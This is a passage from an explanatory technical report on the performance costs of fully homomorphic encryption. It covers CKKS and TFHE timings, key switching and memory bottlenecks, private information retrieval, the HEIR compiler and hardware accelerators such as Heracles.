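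For multiplying two vectors of 4,096 numbers, though, CKKS is faster. It needs one ciphertext multiplication and one rescaling, which are only part of the work in the logistic example that ran in under 0.79 seconds. TFHE needs roughly 1,450 gates, or 19 seconds, to multiply one pair of 16-bit numbers gate by gate, so 4,096 pairs take about 21 hours. The ratio between these times, about 100,000, is only a rough guide because the two programs differ in precision and security, and Chillotti and colleagues describe faster levelled methods for multiplication.

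The bootstrapping times follow a different pattern:

| Scheme | One bootstrapping refreshes | Time | Time per value | Processor (one core or thread) | Stated security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHEW | 1 bit | 0.69 s | 0.69 s | 3 GHz Intel | about 100 bits |
| TFHE | 1 bit | 13 ms | 13 ms | 2.9 GHz Intel i7 | 159 bits (older model) |
| CKKS, 2018 | 128 numbers of 12 bits | 139.8 s | 1.1 s | 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon | 80 bits |

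Per bit, the CKKS refresh took about 90 milliseconds, so in 2018 it was slower than TFHE even by this measure. CKKS's advantage lay in the arithmetic between refreshes. But refreshing 128 numbers took only about five times as long as the 26.6 seconds needed for one, and fuller ciphertexts could reduce the time per number further.

These times are no longer records. *Real-Time FHE Applications and the Era of Encrypted AI*, a 2026 Real World Crypto talk abstract, reports that FHE has become seven times faster each year since 2011, without customised chips. That is close to Gentry's factor of eight, but the abstract does not give a corresponding bootstrapping time. Early single-bit bootstrapping improved at a fairly similar rate. The time fell from Gentry and Halevi's 30 minutes to TFHE's 13 milliseconds in roughly seven years, a factor of about 140,000, or more than fivefold a year.

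Latency cannot have kept improving sevenfold a year up to 2026. Eight more years at that rate would cut 13 milliseconds to about 2 nanoseconds, or seven cycles of a 3 GHz processor, but TFHE's rotation alone has hundreds of steps that must run one after another. The rate is plausible only for throughput on large batches. It would cut CKKS's time per number from 1.1 seconds to about 0.2 microseconds, so refreshing a full ciphertext of 32,768 numbers would take 6 milliseconds.

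## Why encrypted computation still costs so much

A single CKKS multiplication shows most of the overhead. A ring degree N of 65,536 and a modulus Q of 1,500 bits suit programs deep enough to need bootstrapping. At these sizes, a ciphertext is two polynomials, each with 65,536 coefficients of 1,500 bits, for a total of 24.6 MB. It can hold 32,768 real numbers, which would take up 0.26 MB as ordinary 8-byte values, so encryption makes the data 94 times larger.

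The expansion of a full ciphertext depends only on the modulus, because each number takes up four coefficients whatever the ring degree. Those four coefficients take 6,000 bits, compared with 64 for the plain number. A client who encrypts a single number still gets a 24.6 MB ciphertext, 3 million times the size of the number. Ciphertexts shrink during the computation because rescaling shortens the modulus at each level. When only 60 bits of the modulus are left, a full ciphertext takes about 1 MB, less than four times the size of the plain numbers.

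### Why security requires these sizes

The modulus has to be long because each level of multiplication uses up part of it. *End-to-End NTT on FPGA for FHE Acceleration* (Allam, Sanz-González and Spendlhofer, 2026) reports tests in which an encrypted neural network of depth 5 needed a 438-bit modulus, while networks that used 25 levels, some of them for bootstrapping, needed 1,520 bits. Both figures include a temporary extra modulus for key switching, described below.

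As in BGV, a longer modulus needs a higher ring degree to stay secure, and the two rise roughly in proportion in the 2018 parameter tables. At degree 65,536, *Theodosian* (Choi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a modulus of up to 1,746 bits for 128-bit security. Allam and colleagues kept theirs to about 1,550 bits because their secret keys have only 192 non-zero coefficients, and such sparse keys are easier to attack.

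A circuit twice as deep therefore needs a modulus twice as long and a ring twice as large, which makes each ciphertext four times as large. If the program can fill the extra slots, the space per number only doubles. Bootstrapping stops this growth, because a server can refresh its ciphertexts instead of starting with a longer modulus. But the modulus must be long enough for bootstrapping itself, with some levels left over. With the parameters of Choi and colleagues, 13 levels remain after each refresh.

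### The steps of one multiplication

Processors work on 64-bit words, so FHE libraries use the Chinese remainder theorem to represent each 1,500-bit coefficient by its remainders modulo 25 primes of about 60 bits. A polynomial's 65,536 remainders modulo one prime are called a limb, and a ciphertext has 50 limbs. The server can add and multiply each limb separately.

Multiplying two polynomials by the schoolbook method would take 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, multiplications per limb. The server avoids this by using the number-theoretic transform (NTT), a Fourier transform that uses exact arithmetic modulo a prime. The NTT replaces a polynomial's coefficients with its values at 65,536 points, so the server can multiply two polynomials value by value.

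The transform consists of small steps called butterflies, each of which turns two numbers x and y into x + wy and x − wy for a known constant w. In the packing example, evaluating the polynomial 4 + 4x modulo 17 took a single butterfly. The polynomial's values at 4 and 13 (which is −4) are 4 + 4·4 = 3 and 4 − 4·4 = 5, so the product 4·4 is computed only once. For 65,536 coefficients, the transform has 16 rounds of 32,768 butterflies, or about 524,000 multiplications.

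Libraries normally keep ciphertexts in transformed form, so multiplying two of them requires no transforms at first. From (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), the server computes a₁a₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ and b₁b₂. That takes 6.6 million multiplications, but the server still has to relinearise the result to remove its s² part. It does this by key switching:

1. The server splits the s² part into seven digits of up to four limbs each, because multiplying the evaluation key by the full 1,500-bit numbers would add too much noise.
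2. It extends each digit from its own few primes to all 25, plus four temporary ones.
3. It multiplies each digit by the matching part of the evaluation key and adds up the results.
4. It divides by the product of the temporary primes, which reduces the noise from the key by the same factor.

The second and fourth steps combine remainders from different primes, which works only on coefficients, so the server has to undo the transform before each one and redo it afterwards. Rescaling, which divides the ciphertext by one of its primes, has the same problem. The table counts the work for the example under the usual procedure, without special shortcuts.

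| Step | Transforms of one limb | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the two ciphertexts | 0 | 7 million |
| Key switching: split and extend the digits | 203 | 149 million |
| Key switching: multiply by the evaluation key | 0 | 27 million |
| Key switching: divide by the temporary primes | 58 | 47 million |
| Rescaling | 50 | 29 million |
| Total | 311 | 259 million |

The server thus performs about 8,000 multiplications for each of the 32,768 products, and each one is a modular multiplication that takes several processor instructions. The transforms account for 63% of these multiplications. Allam and colleagues likewise found that transforms took an average of 63% of processor time in neural network inference. One transform took 615 microseconds on their server's CPU, so 311 transforms would take about 0.19 seconds. A 3 GHz processor that multiplies one pair of unencrypted numbers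 per clock cycle would compute all 32,768 products in 11 microseconds.

Faster transforms alone can't close this gap. Allam and colleagues moved the transforms to a reprogrammable chip that performed them up to 22 times faster, but inference as a whole became only about twice as fast.

Key switching accounts for 86% of the multiplications in the table. *Dataflow-Oriented Classification and Performance Analysis of GPU-Accelerated Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) reports that it takes about 70% of the running time of typical CKKS programs. Rotating the slots also requires key switching, so moving encrypted numbers around takes nearly as much computation as multiplying them. *Does Fully Homomorphic Encryption Need Compute Acceleration?* (de Castro, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which a multiplication takes 1.83 billion operations, a rotation 1.53 billion and an addition only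 9 million. Splitting the ciphertext into fewer, longer digits would reduce the work and the size of the keys, but longer digits need a longer temporary modulus, which counts towards the security limit.

### Waiting for memory

The evaluation key for this multiplication takes up 213 MB, and the server needs another key of that size for every distance by which it rotates the slots. Moving so much data can take longer than computing with it. De Castro and colleagues modelled a larger multiplication, with degree 131,072, 35 limbs and ciphertexts of 73 MB. It moves 1.93 GB between the processor and main memory, slightly more than one byte per operation.

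Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU, can do about 12 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. At full speed it would finish the arithmetic in 0.1 milliseconds, but the transfers would take 1.2 milliseconds. The real gap is smaller, because each modular operation takes several GPU instructions.

The order in which the server reads the data adds to the delay. A transform works through one limb at a time, whereas extending a digit combines the same coefficient from several limbs. In a simulation by de Castro and colleagues, reading 35 limbs from memory took 2.3 milliseconds limb by limb and 9.2 milliseconds coefficient by coefficient. Rearranging the data in memory changed these times to 2.5 and 2.2 milliseconds, respectively.

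De Castro and colleagues also found ways to reuse data while it was in the processor's cache and to skip some steps. Half of each evaluation key is random, so the server can regenerate that half from a short seed instead of fetching it from memory. Together with new parameters, these changes reduced the memory traffic of one bootstrapping from 208 to 45 GB, and the arithmetic from 150 to 79 billion operations. They judged the new ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic to be roughly in balance for server CPUs but still far too low for GPUs. More arithmetic units would therefore help little on a GPU unless its memory also became faster.

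Choi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring a newer GPU, the RTX 5090, whose 98 MB cache can hold several ciphertexts. The bottleneck had moved from main memory to the connection between the cache and the processor cores. The main programs ran only 7% to 20% faster when the researchers deleted the essential arithmetic. A single key-switching operation on a ciphertext of about 25 MB moved 786 MB of data.

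One bootstrapping moved 53 GB, which takes at least 8.8 milliseconds at the cache's full speed, and their program took 15.2. Without reducing the data moved, better programming could therefore make it at most 1.73 times faster on that GPU. Changes to the algorithm reduced the traffic to 44 GB and the time to 12.8 milliseconds. Data movement also limits specialised chips. According to *ARK* (2022), an earlier accelerator design, scaled up for bootstrapping, would use only 9% to 13% of its multiplying capacity in two of the main steps, because the data would arrive too slowly.

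### Every row, every branch

A program that runs on encrypted data also has to perform more operations than an ordinary one, because it runs as a circuit, which can't branch on the data, stop at a match or skip irrelevant records. Cryptographers call such programs oblivious.

Suppose a server holds an unencrypted table of a million rows, and a client wants one row without revealing which. An ordinary lookup goes straight to that row. In an encrypted lookup, the client encrypts the 20 binary digits of the row number, and the server compares them with the number of every row. For each digit of a row's number, the server uses the client's corresponding encrypted bit b if the digit is 1, and 1 − b if it is 0. The product of these 20 factors is 1 for the requested row and 0 for all others. The server multiplies each row's content by its product and adds the results, leaving only the requested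 row. This takes 19 multiplications of encrypted values per row, or 19 million in total.

If each row is one number, packing reduces the multiplications from 19 million to about 60. The table fits into 31 blocks of 32,768 rows, and the first five bits of the row number identify the block. The client encrypts those five bits, each copied into every slot. The server combines them into one selector per block, which takes about 30 ciphertext multiplications, then multiplies each block by its selector and adds the results. The client decrypts the selected block and reads the right row from it. The server must still process all million rows, because skipping one would reveal that the client had not asked for it. A table ten times longer would therefore take about ten times the work.

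The same constraint affects every program. A loop has to run for the longest time any input might need, unless the client is willing to reveal the actual running time. Lin, Mook and Wichs (2022) point out in *Doubly Efficient Private Information Retrieval and Fully Homomorphic RAM Computation* that even a program that reads all its data can take quadratically longer as a circuit than on a random-access machine, which can jump to any address in memory.

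One small advantage of obliviousness is that the server knows the whole sequence of operations beforehand. Choi and colleagues used this to submit the roughly 1,500 separate GPU programs in a bootstrapping as one job, which saved 2 to 5 microseconds per program.

### Preparing the table in advance

Lin and colleagues proved that a server can avoid reading the whole table by reorganising it first. The server describes the table as a polynomial whose value at a row's number is that row's content. It then stores a large data structure from which it can work out the polynomial's value at any point by reading a few entries. To look up a row, the client encrypts the digits of the row number in a scheme whose ciphertexts are elements of a ring, and the server uses the data structure to evaluate the polynomial directly on the ciphertexts. The entries it reads are visible to the server, but they depend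 only on the ciphertexts, which look random.

For a table of N bits, the data structure takes up about N^(1+ε) bits, for any constant ε > 0, and a query takes time polylogarithmic in N. The security proof assumes only Ring-LWE. Lin and colleagues extended the method to whole programs. A program that runs for T steps takes about T^(1+ε) steps under encryption, up to polylogarithmic factors. This extension also assumes circular security.

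For a database of 2²³ (about 8 million) entries, the best version published by 2025 would have needed 733 TB of storage and over 2³⁷ memory reads per query, according to *Towards Making Doubly-Efficient PIR Practical* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). That is more than 16,000 reads for every entry in the database, so scanning the whole table would have taken far less work. Xiao and colleagues reduced the storage to 171 GB and answered 5,461 queries together in 112 seconds, an average of 21 milliseconds per query, but a client with only one query gains little from this.

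Preprocessing can take less storage if a scheme gives up some generality. The scheme in *Doubly-Efficient Secret-Key PIR with Low Storage Overhead* (Chen, Ishai and colleagues, 2026) stores a 37 GB database in 4.2 times its original size and reads less than 600 KB per query. But only clients with a secret key can use it, and it relies on less familiar assumptions about scrambled error-correcting codes. The scheme in *Doubly-Efficient Private Information Retrieval from Modular Forms* (Henzinger and Ragavan, 2026) needs just one extra bit of storage per server, but it requires at least two servers that don't share the queries they receive. With two servers, each query takes time proportional to about n^0.82 for an n-bit database.

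### Comparisons and maxima

In CKKS, BGV and BFV, the server has to express comparisons as polynomials. The CKKS version is only approximate, and *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* points out that it is never reliable when the two values are nearly equal, which rules the method out where even small errors matter, as in some genomic and financial calculations.

Finding the largest of 1,000 numbers in a knockout tournament takes ten successive rounds of comparisons. The method described earlier uses 16 levels per round, even when the numbers differ by a tenth of the range. The 1,500-bit modulus allows only 24 levels, so the server must bootstrap in nearly every round.

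BGV and BFV can compare numbers exactly, but the polynomials required are very large. With plaintexts modulo the prime 65,537, the expression 1 − (x − a)⁶⁵⁵³⁶ is 1 if x equals a and 0 otherwise. The server can compute it with 16 squarings, so one equality test uses 16 levels. Testing whether x is greater than a generally takes a polynomial with thousands of terms. The number of multiplications grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs, to roughly 256 for 16-bit numbers and 65,536 for 32-bit ones.

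Since TFHE is good at comparisons but slow at multiplication, a server can also do the arithmetic in a packed scheme and convert the ciphertexts to TFHE for the comparisons. But the conversion gets exponentially slower as the numbers get longer. *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* gives 43.8 seconds for 6-bit inputs and 162.7 seconds for 8-bit ones.

### Sending smaller ciphertexts

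Hybrid homomorphic encryption, also called transciphering, avoids most of the expansion when a client uploads data. The client sends symmetric ciphertexts, and the server converts them into homomorphic ones, as in the AES experiments of 2012. In the CKKS example, the client would upload 0.26 MB instead of 24.6 MB. *Presto* (2025) points out that encryption is also much less work for the client, which matters for phones and battery-powered sensors.

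But the server now has to decrypt everything under encryption before it can start. AES was designed for ordinary processors and uses many levels. Cryptographers have therefore designed ciphers with fewer or simpler multiplications, starting with LowMC in 2015. According to *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), the best known are now PASTA, HERA and Elisabeth. Using so little multiplication also gives attackers a simpler structure to work with. In 2023 Henri Gilbert and three colleagues found a way to recover the key of Elisabeth-4 in about 2⁸⁸ operations, although its designers had aimed for 2¹²⁸.

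Abdinasibfar, Nuoskala and Michalas (2026), in *HHE Kombat*, compared 19 open-source frameworks with 218 cipher benchmarks and separated those that reached 128-bit security from those that did not. *Efficient Mod Approximation and Its Applications to CKKS Ciphertexts* (2025) lists offline preparation and more complicated key management as further drawbacks of the hybrid approach, and proposes packing the data more tightly within CKKS instead.

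Hybrid encryption doesn't shorten the answer, which returns to the client as an FHE ciphertext, as *Bidirectional Biometric Authentication Using Transciphering and (T)FHE* (2025) notes. The server can instead compress the answer using an additive encryption scheme such as Paillier's. Decrypting an LWE ciphertext mostly means computing b − ⟨a, s⟩, a sum with known coefficients, and only removing the noise is more complicated. If the server has the key s encrypted under Paillier's scheme, it can compute this sum for many ciphertexts and put the results into one compact Paillier ciphertext. *HE is all you need* (2023) uses additive encryption this way.

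In 2019 Zvika Brakerski and three colleagues proved that, for long outputs, such methods can bring the ratio of ciphertext length to plaintext length as close to 1 as desired. FHE therefore does not inherently require large expansion in transit, but the server still needs the large ciphertexts while it computes.

### Which costs are inherent

A server that stores only the database must read all of it. Amos Beimel, Yuval Ishai and Tal Malkin proved this in 2000 for any number of servers. Henzinger and Ragavan note that if the servers also store b preprocessed bits, the proven minimum for an n-bit database falls to about n/b steps, which is negligible once b is as large as the database. Known schemes are far from this minimum. They either save very little time or need more storage, and for a single server the storage needed is enormous.

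A theorem in *Lower Bounds for PIR with Preprocessing from Blackbox Cryptography* (Hoover, Persiano and Yeo, 2026) explains part of the difficulty. It states that no single-server scheme of this kind can answer queries in less than linear time if it uses cryptography as a black box, without exploiting its internal structure. The theorem covers schemes that any client can use and in which the server prepares the database without cryptography. The construction by Lin and colleagues avoids this limit by using the algebra of Ring-LWE ciphertexts. That algebra comes from structured lattices, the type that Anthropic's attack of November 2026 targets. *Barely Doubly-Efficient SimplePIR* (Lee, 2025) gives a simple alternative based on plain LWE, but it is only slightly faster than reading the whole database.

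No comparable theorem is known for arithmetic, and nothing proved so far rules out a scheme with 10 multiplications per encrypted product instead of 8,000. The theorem on polylogarithmic overhead limits only how fast that overhead grows with the security level. Large rings, long moduli and key switching are features of the efficient schemes known today, all of which hide data with noise. De Castro and colleagues suggested looking for ways to shrink or eliminate the switching keys, but doubted that the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic would improve drastically without a major overhaul of FHE schemes. Lower bounds on running time are hard to prove even for unencrypted problems, so the absence of one for FHE is only weak evidence that a much faster scheme exists.

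## Libraries, compilers and chips since 2013

In 2013, Shai Halevi and Victor Shoup released HElib, the library used for the 2015 AES timings. Its users had to arrange their data in slots and choose the number of levels largely by themselves. Microsoft's SEAL followed in 2015 and was easier to use, but it does not implement bootstrapping, so its programs have a fixed depth. In 2019, researchers at EPFL in Switzerland published Lattigo, which is written in Go. OpenFHE, which the developers of several earlier libraries released together in 2022, covers both the packed schemes and the FHEW family. TFHE-rs, from the Paris company Zama, lets Rust programmers add, multiply and compare encrypted whole numbers with the usual symbols.

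Compilers automate the work of turning a program into a sequence of operations that a library can carry out. Google's first, the Transpiler of 2021, converted C++ programs into logic gates for TFHE. *HEIR* (Ali, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it tended to take hours to compile programs of modest size. Other compilers unrolled every loop, which is impractical when loops are deeply nested, or handled only neural networks, which are easier to compile because they use few kinds of operation. Most of them supported only one scheme and one library, and shared that library's limitations. Compilers that targeted SEAL, which lacks bootstrapping, usually could not bootstrap either.

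HEIR is Google's attempt at a compiler for all the main schemes. *Expanding our Fully Homomorphic Encryption offering* announced it together with Jaxite, a library that runs FHE on graphics processors and Google's AI chips (TPUs). HEIR translates a program in stages, from ordinary arithmetic on values marked as secret down to calls to OpenFHE, Lattigo, TFHE-rs or Jaxite. Researchers can replace one stage and keep the rest, which lets them compare methods that previously existed only in separate tools.

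### What a compiler has to decide

For a packed scheme, the compiler has to choose which number goes in which slot. Ali and colleagues use the example of a loop that multiplies two lists of eight numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. A literal translation would pull each number out of its slot and multiply eight times. HEIR multiplies the two packed ciphertexts once, rotates the result by four slots and adds it to the unrotated copy. It then repeats the step with rotations of two slots and one slot, so it needs three rotations instead of seven. If the products are 1 to 8, the slots hold 6, 8, 10 and 12 (twice over) after the first addition, 16 and 20 (alternating) after the second, and 36 everywhere after the third.

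Storing a matrix by its diagonals reduces the number of rotations a server needs to multiply it by a vector. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), for example, has diagonals (1, 4) and (2, 3). To multiply it by the vector (5, 6), the server multiplies the first diagonal by (5, 6) and the second by the rotated vector (6, 5), which gives (5, 24) and (12, 15). Their sum, (17, 39), is the correct result. For a matrix with 128 rows and columns, this method takes 127 rotations, while computing each row separately, as in the loop above, would take seven per row, or 896 in total.

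The best layout for one step may not suit the next, and rearranging the slots requires more rotations and masks. HEIR starts with a default layout, goes forward through the program and inserts a conversion wherever two layouts clash. It then works backwards, moving conversions earlier or merging them when it estimates that this will reduce computation. The method is greedy: it takes each saving as it finds it, so it can miss a better arrangement of the whole program.

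The compiler also has to choose the modulus. The size of each prime in it should depend on how much noise the program produces, but the noise also depends on the primes. For BGV, HEIR first assumes that every prime has 60 bits, estimates the noise, and then chooses primes that fit. One estimation method assumes worst-case noise growth at every multiplication and leaves far too much room. Another uses average growth and leaves about 10 bits to spare. A statistical method comes within a few bits of the actual noise, but Ali and colleagues warn that it may underestimate, in which case the program could return wrong answers.

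Relinearisation and bootstrapping can often be delayed, which can save a lot of work. A server that adds up 100 products can relinearise each one, or add them first and relinearise only the sum. HEIR uses a general-purpose optimisation solver to decide when to relinearise, but it places CKKS bootstrapping greedily. Greedy placement might delay bootstrapping until a program's levels are exhausted and ten ciphertexts need refreshing, even though a single refresh one step earlier would have been enough.

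TFHE has no slots to arrange. When compiling for it, HEIR uses Yosys, an open-source chip-design tool, to search for a small circuit of gates or lookup tables that implements the program.

### What the programmer still has to know

A compiler can't read the encrypted data, so the programmer has to supply facts about it. HEIR needs an upper limit for every loop whose length depends on a secret. For CKKS, it also needs the number of bits in the scale factor, and the degree and input range of each polynomial it substitutes for a function.

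A polynomial approximation can give a badly wrong answer when an input falls outside the range it was designed for. The polynomial 0.5 + 0.15x − 0.0016x³ stays within about 0.12 of the sigmoid, the S-shaped function in many neural networks, for x between −8 and 8. At x = 16 the sigmoid is almost exactly 1, but the polynomial gives about −3.7. The server would keep computing with this value because it has only ciphertexts and can't detect the error.

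One remedy is to change the model. Niobium (2026), an American company that builds FHE hardware, retrained its version of the card-fraud detector so that the inputs to each non-linear step stayed within the range a degree-5 polynomial can cover. Choosing such changes requires knowing both the model and the scheme, and a compiler that receives a finished model cannot retrain it.

Kun, who leads much of the work on HEIR at Google, lists other manual steps. HEIR does not yet support every operation in PyTorch, the most common toolkit for neural networks, and users have to mark the secret inputs themselves. The fraud detector loses about two bits of precision under encryption. Compiler settings can reduce this loss but make the program slower, and Kun writes that choosing them takes expertise in homomorphic encryption. To help with debugging, HEIR can run the program without encryption or decrypt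 intermediate results during a test.

A system's security also depends on who sees the results. Even if a compiler produced a correct CKKS program for the pooled hospital records described earlier, the hospitals could still expose the key by sharing exact averages with researchers.

In August 2025, Ali and colleagues knew of no publicly described production system built with a compiler. In all the known systems, teams of cryptographers had optimised fairly simple circuits by hand. A year later, Kun (2026) wrote in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* that efficient manual conversion still required a team of cryptographers, and that one-click conversion was HEIR's goal. Coding agents may supply some of the expertise. In October 2026, Niobium published instructions that lead an agent through the eleven stages the company's engineers follow, starting with defining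 who may learn what.

### Four models on one processor thread

Kun published four models in 2026 to demonstrate what HEIR can compile. The larger ones need 60 to 90 GiB of memory.

| Model | Hardware for encrypted run | Encrypted time | Unencrypted time, CPU | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-fraud detector, three layers | one CPU thread | 2.02 s | 0.52 ms | about 4,000 |
| Network-intrusion detector | one CPU thread | 30 s | – | – |
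| Recommender | one CPU thread | 5 min | 10 ms | 30,000 |
| Recommender | one GPU | about 500 ms | 10 ms | 50 |
| Spoken-keyword detector, ten layers | one CPU thread | 20 min | – | – |

The fraud detector is an easy case because its 82 inputs fit into one ciphertext, it needs no bootstrapping, and its weights are not encrypted, which makes the multiplications faster. The first layer takes about 1.2 of the 2 seconds. Encrypting the input adds 19 milliseconds, and decrypting the answer adds half a millisecond.

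Even so, the factor of 4,000 probably understates the slowdown from encrypting the arithmetic. A network with 82 inputs and layers of 128, 64 and 2 performs about 19,000 multiplications, which a 3 GHz processor can do in 6 microseconds at one per clock cycle. Most of the 0.52 milliseconds must therefore go on other things, such as PyTorch's overhead. Compared with the multiplications alone, the encrypted model is over 300,000 times slower. The smaller figure is reasonable for someone replacing an existing PyTorch service, but a larger model would spread the fixed overhead over more arithmetic, so its slowdown would be closer to the larger figure. This may partly explain why the recommender's slowdown on the same kind of hardware is 30,000.

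Some uses, such as the keyword detector, are far from practical. The detector is meant to let a voice assistant recognise its wake word without access to the user's unencrypted speech, but it takes 20 minutes to return an answer. Kun knew of several fixes but ran out of time to make them before publication.

The 50-fold slowdown for the recommender compares the encrypted model on a GPU with the unencrypted model on a single CPU thread. The GPU, which is similar to Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, ran the encrypted model 600 times faster than the thread did. If the unencrypted model also ran 600 times faster on that GPU when processing large batches, the slowdown would return to 30,000. If it ran only 60 times faster, the slowdown would be 3,000. A single unencrypted request might run no faster on the GPU, because its 10 milliseconds may already be mostly overhead, so a user who only cares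 about waiting time could fairly use the factor of 50.

An encrypted recommendation on the GPU takes only 50 times as long as an ordinary one on a single CPU thread, but it costs the operator 2,500 times as much if each second on the GPU costs 50 times as much as a second on the thread.

Neither figure includes loading the user's evaluation keys. Kun estimates that moving 40 GiB of keys from disk to the GPU takes hundreds of milliseconds, about as long as the computation, and that the GPU can't serve anyone else meanwhile. Most of these keys are for bootstrapping. An application that avoids bootstrapping might need only 1 GiB per user, so a large GPU could hold the keys of perhaps 50 users at once. Kun doesn't expect the problem to go away soon, because newer schemes with potentially lower latency tend to have larger keys.

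### Programs that mix arithmetic with comparisons

Neural networks suit packed schemes because most of their work is multiplication and addition. Many other programs also sort, search or choose the largest value. In *SoK*, presented at the privacy conference PETS, Xue, Xin and colleagues (2026) asked which forms of FHE can handle both kinds of work. They sorted existing methods into ten approaches and timed the three most promising. The tests first used workloads that combined the two kinds of operation, with numbers of different lengths and with packing on or off, and then five applications that handle sensitive data.

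An earlier version of the work, *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, reported large overheads for all the general methods. Efficiency depended heavily on how many values the server could process together, whether the scheme worked on whole numbers or bits, and whether the answer had to be exact.

Ahmed, Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026) ran 18 sorting algorithms in three schemes and found that TFHE, which encrypts data bit by bit, was the most efficient. Sorting networks worked best because they compare the same positions in the same order whatever the data are, so they never have to branch. One of them, odd-even merge sort, sorts 1,024 numbers in 24,063 steps, each of which compares two numbers and swaps them if necessary.

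At TFHE's early speed of 13 milliseconds per gate, one such step on 32-bit numbers takes about 2.9 seconds, of which the comparison takes 1.25 and selecting the smaller and larger number bit by bit takes the rest. The whole sort would take over 19 hours on one processor core. An ordinary program sorts 1,024 numbers in tens of microseconds, so the encrypted sort is at least several hundred million times slower. Faster gates have since reduced the gap, but Kun's figure of 4,000 clearly can't be used to estimate how much slower a program full of comparisons would run.

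### Accelerators on paper

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has paid for much of the effort to speed up FHE. Its PROCEED programme (Programming Computation on Encrypted Data), which began around 2011 with a budget of about $20 million, funded better algorithms and software for FHE and secure multiparty computation, as well as early hardware. DPRIVE (Data Protection in Virtual Environments), announced in 2021, focused on chips. DARPA wanted encrypted programs to run nearly as fast as unencrypted ones, and chose teams led by Duality, Galois, SRI International and Intel. Intel hoped to cut processing times by up to five orders of magnitude. According to its announcement, reprinted by TechPowerUp, the work would progress in phases from circuit blocks to a complete chip and its software, with Microsoft as the cloud partner.

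A specialised chip can have thousands of modular arithmetic units and keep far more data close to them, which reduces the time spent waiting for memory.

F1, a design published in 2021 by researchers at MIT, the University of Michigan and SRI, was the first of these chips meant to run complete FHE programs. In simulation, it was on average 5,400 times faster than software on a four-core Intel Xeon. But *SoK* (2022), a survey of FHE accelerators, points out that F1 supports ring degrees only up to 16,384, too small to bootstrap a full ciphertext securely. F1 was therefore best suited to shallow programs.

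CraterLake, the 2022 follow-up to F1, uses polynomials of degree 65,536. During key switching, it sends data straight from one step to the next instead of returning it to memory. In its designers' simulations, it ran programs an average of 4,600 times faster than a 32-core processor. This is a stronger result than F1's similar figure because CraterLake was compared with a processor that had eight times as many cores, and it ran deeper programs.

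According to *Osiris* (2024), CraterLake was the first to run ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network commonly used as a test, in under a second, and two later designs, ARK and SHARP, reduced that time by another factor of three. SHARP uses 36-bit words. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the word length, so a 36-bit multiplier takes about a third of the area of a 64-bit one. *FLASH-FHE* (2025) lists SHARP at 179 square millimetres and ARK at 418, both in a 7-nanometre process, and CraterLake at 472 in an older process.

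Nobody had built these four chips when their designers published the figures. A simulation can count clock cycles accurately, but it can't show whether a physical chip will reach the planned clock speed, stay cool enough or come with software that keeps its processing units busy. The same uncertainty affects comparisons in papers on newer designs. *FLASH-FHE*, for example, takes the running times of competing designs from their own papers, which it notes is common practice.

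### GPUs and finished chips

GPUs already exist in large numbers. *ARK* cites a GPU program that bootstrapped 242 times faster than a CPU, mainly because it combined several steps into one and so moved less data. Google's TPUs, designed for neural networks, can also do the work. A 2026 conference poster on the HEIR compiler, also titled *HEIR*, reports a CKKS bootstrapping time of 20 milliseconds on TPUs. Choi and colleagues report a shorter time of 12.8 milliseconds on a consumer GPU, but the two programs may not use the same parameters. These are measurements on working hardware. Kun expects GPUs and TPUs to bring FHE into production before companies can install specialised chips in large numbers.

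Intel demonstrated Heracles, the chip from its DPRIVE project, in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that, by Intel's figures, Heracles performed seven basic FHE operations between 1,074 and 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon W7-3455. The chip runs at 1.2 GHz, uses up to 176 watts and has 8,192 arithmetic lanes, 64 MB of fast working memory and 48 GB of main memory. It supports BGV, BFV and CKKS and plugs into an ordinary server.

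Intel's test may have used only one of the Xeon's 24 cores, or software that made poor use of them. At one operation per lane in each cycle, Heracles can perform at most 9.8 trillion modular operations per second. A processor 5,547 times slower could perform at most 1.8 billion, which is less than one per clock cycle for a single Xeon core. A program that kept all the cores busy could narrow the gap considerably. Whole programs also speed up less than individual operations do, because they spend some of their time fetching data and doing work the chip does not accelerate.

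Heracles is still a large advance, but it does not eliminate the overhead. The CKKS multiplication described in the previous section required 311 transforms with 60-bit primes. With primes that fit Heracles's 32-bit lanes, it would require about 622, or roughly 326 million butterflies. If each lane completes one butterfly per cycle, the transforms alone take 33 microseconds, three times as long as one core of an ordinary processor needs to multiply the 32,768 unencrypted pairs. The 213 MB evaluation key would also have to come from main memory, since it is more than three times the size of the chip's working memory.

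| Hardware | Speed-up | Baseline | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, 2021 | 5,400 on average | four-core Xeon | simulation |
| CraterLake, 2022 | 4,600 on average | 32-core CPU | simulation |
| ARK and SHARP | about 3 on ResNet-20 | CraterLake | simulation |
| GPU program cited by *ARK* | 242 for bootstrapping | CPU | measurement |
| GPU, Kun's recommender | about 600 | one CPU thread | measurement |
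| Heracles, 2026 | 1,074 to 5,547 on single operations | 24-core Xeon | Intel's figures for the finished chip |

Niobium offers an encrypted cloud service called the Fog, on which developers can run its fraud detector, an encrypted image classifier and a search through a list of up to a million names. Niobium announced these applications in October 2026 without giving a speed-up or a baseline, or stating whether the Fog runs on a Niobium chip. Kun wrote in August that Google planned near-term demonstrations of the latency benefits of accelerators from Niobium, Cornami, Belfort and Optalysys, whose design uses light for part of the arithmetic. So far, Heracles is the only specialised chip covered here with published figures from finished silicon.

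Kun's colleague Shruthi Gorantala is organising a common set of benchmarks for the industry. Google wants the benchmarks partly to decide which special hardware to put in its own data centres.

### Sevenfold a year

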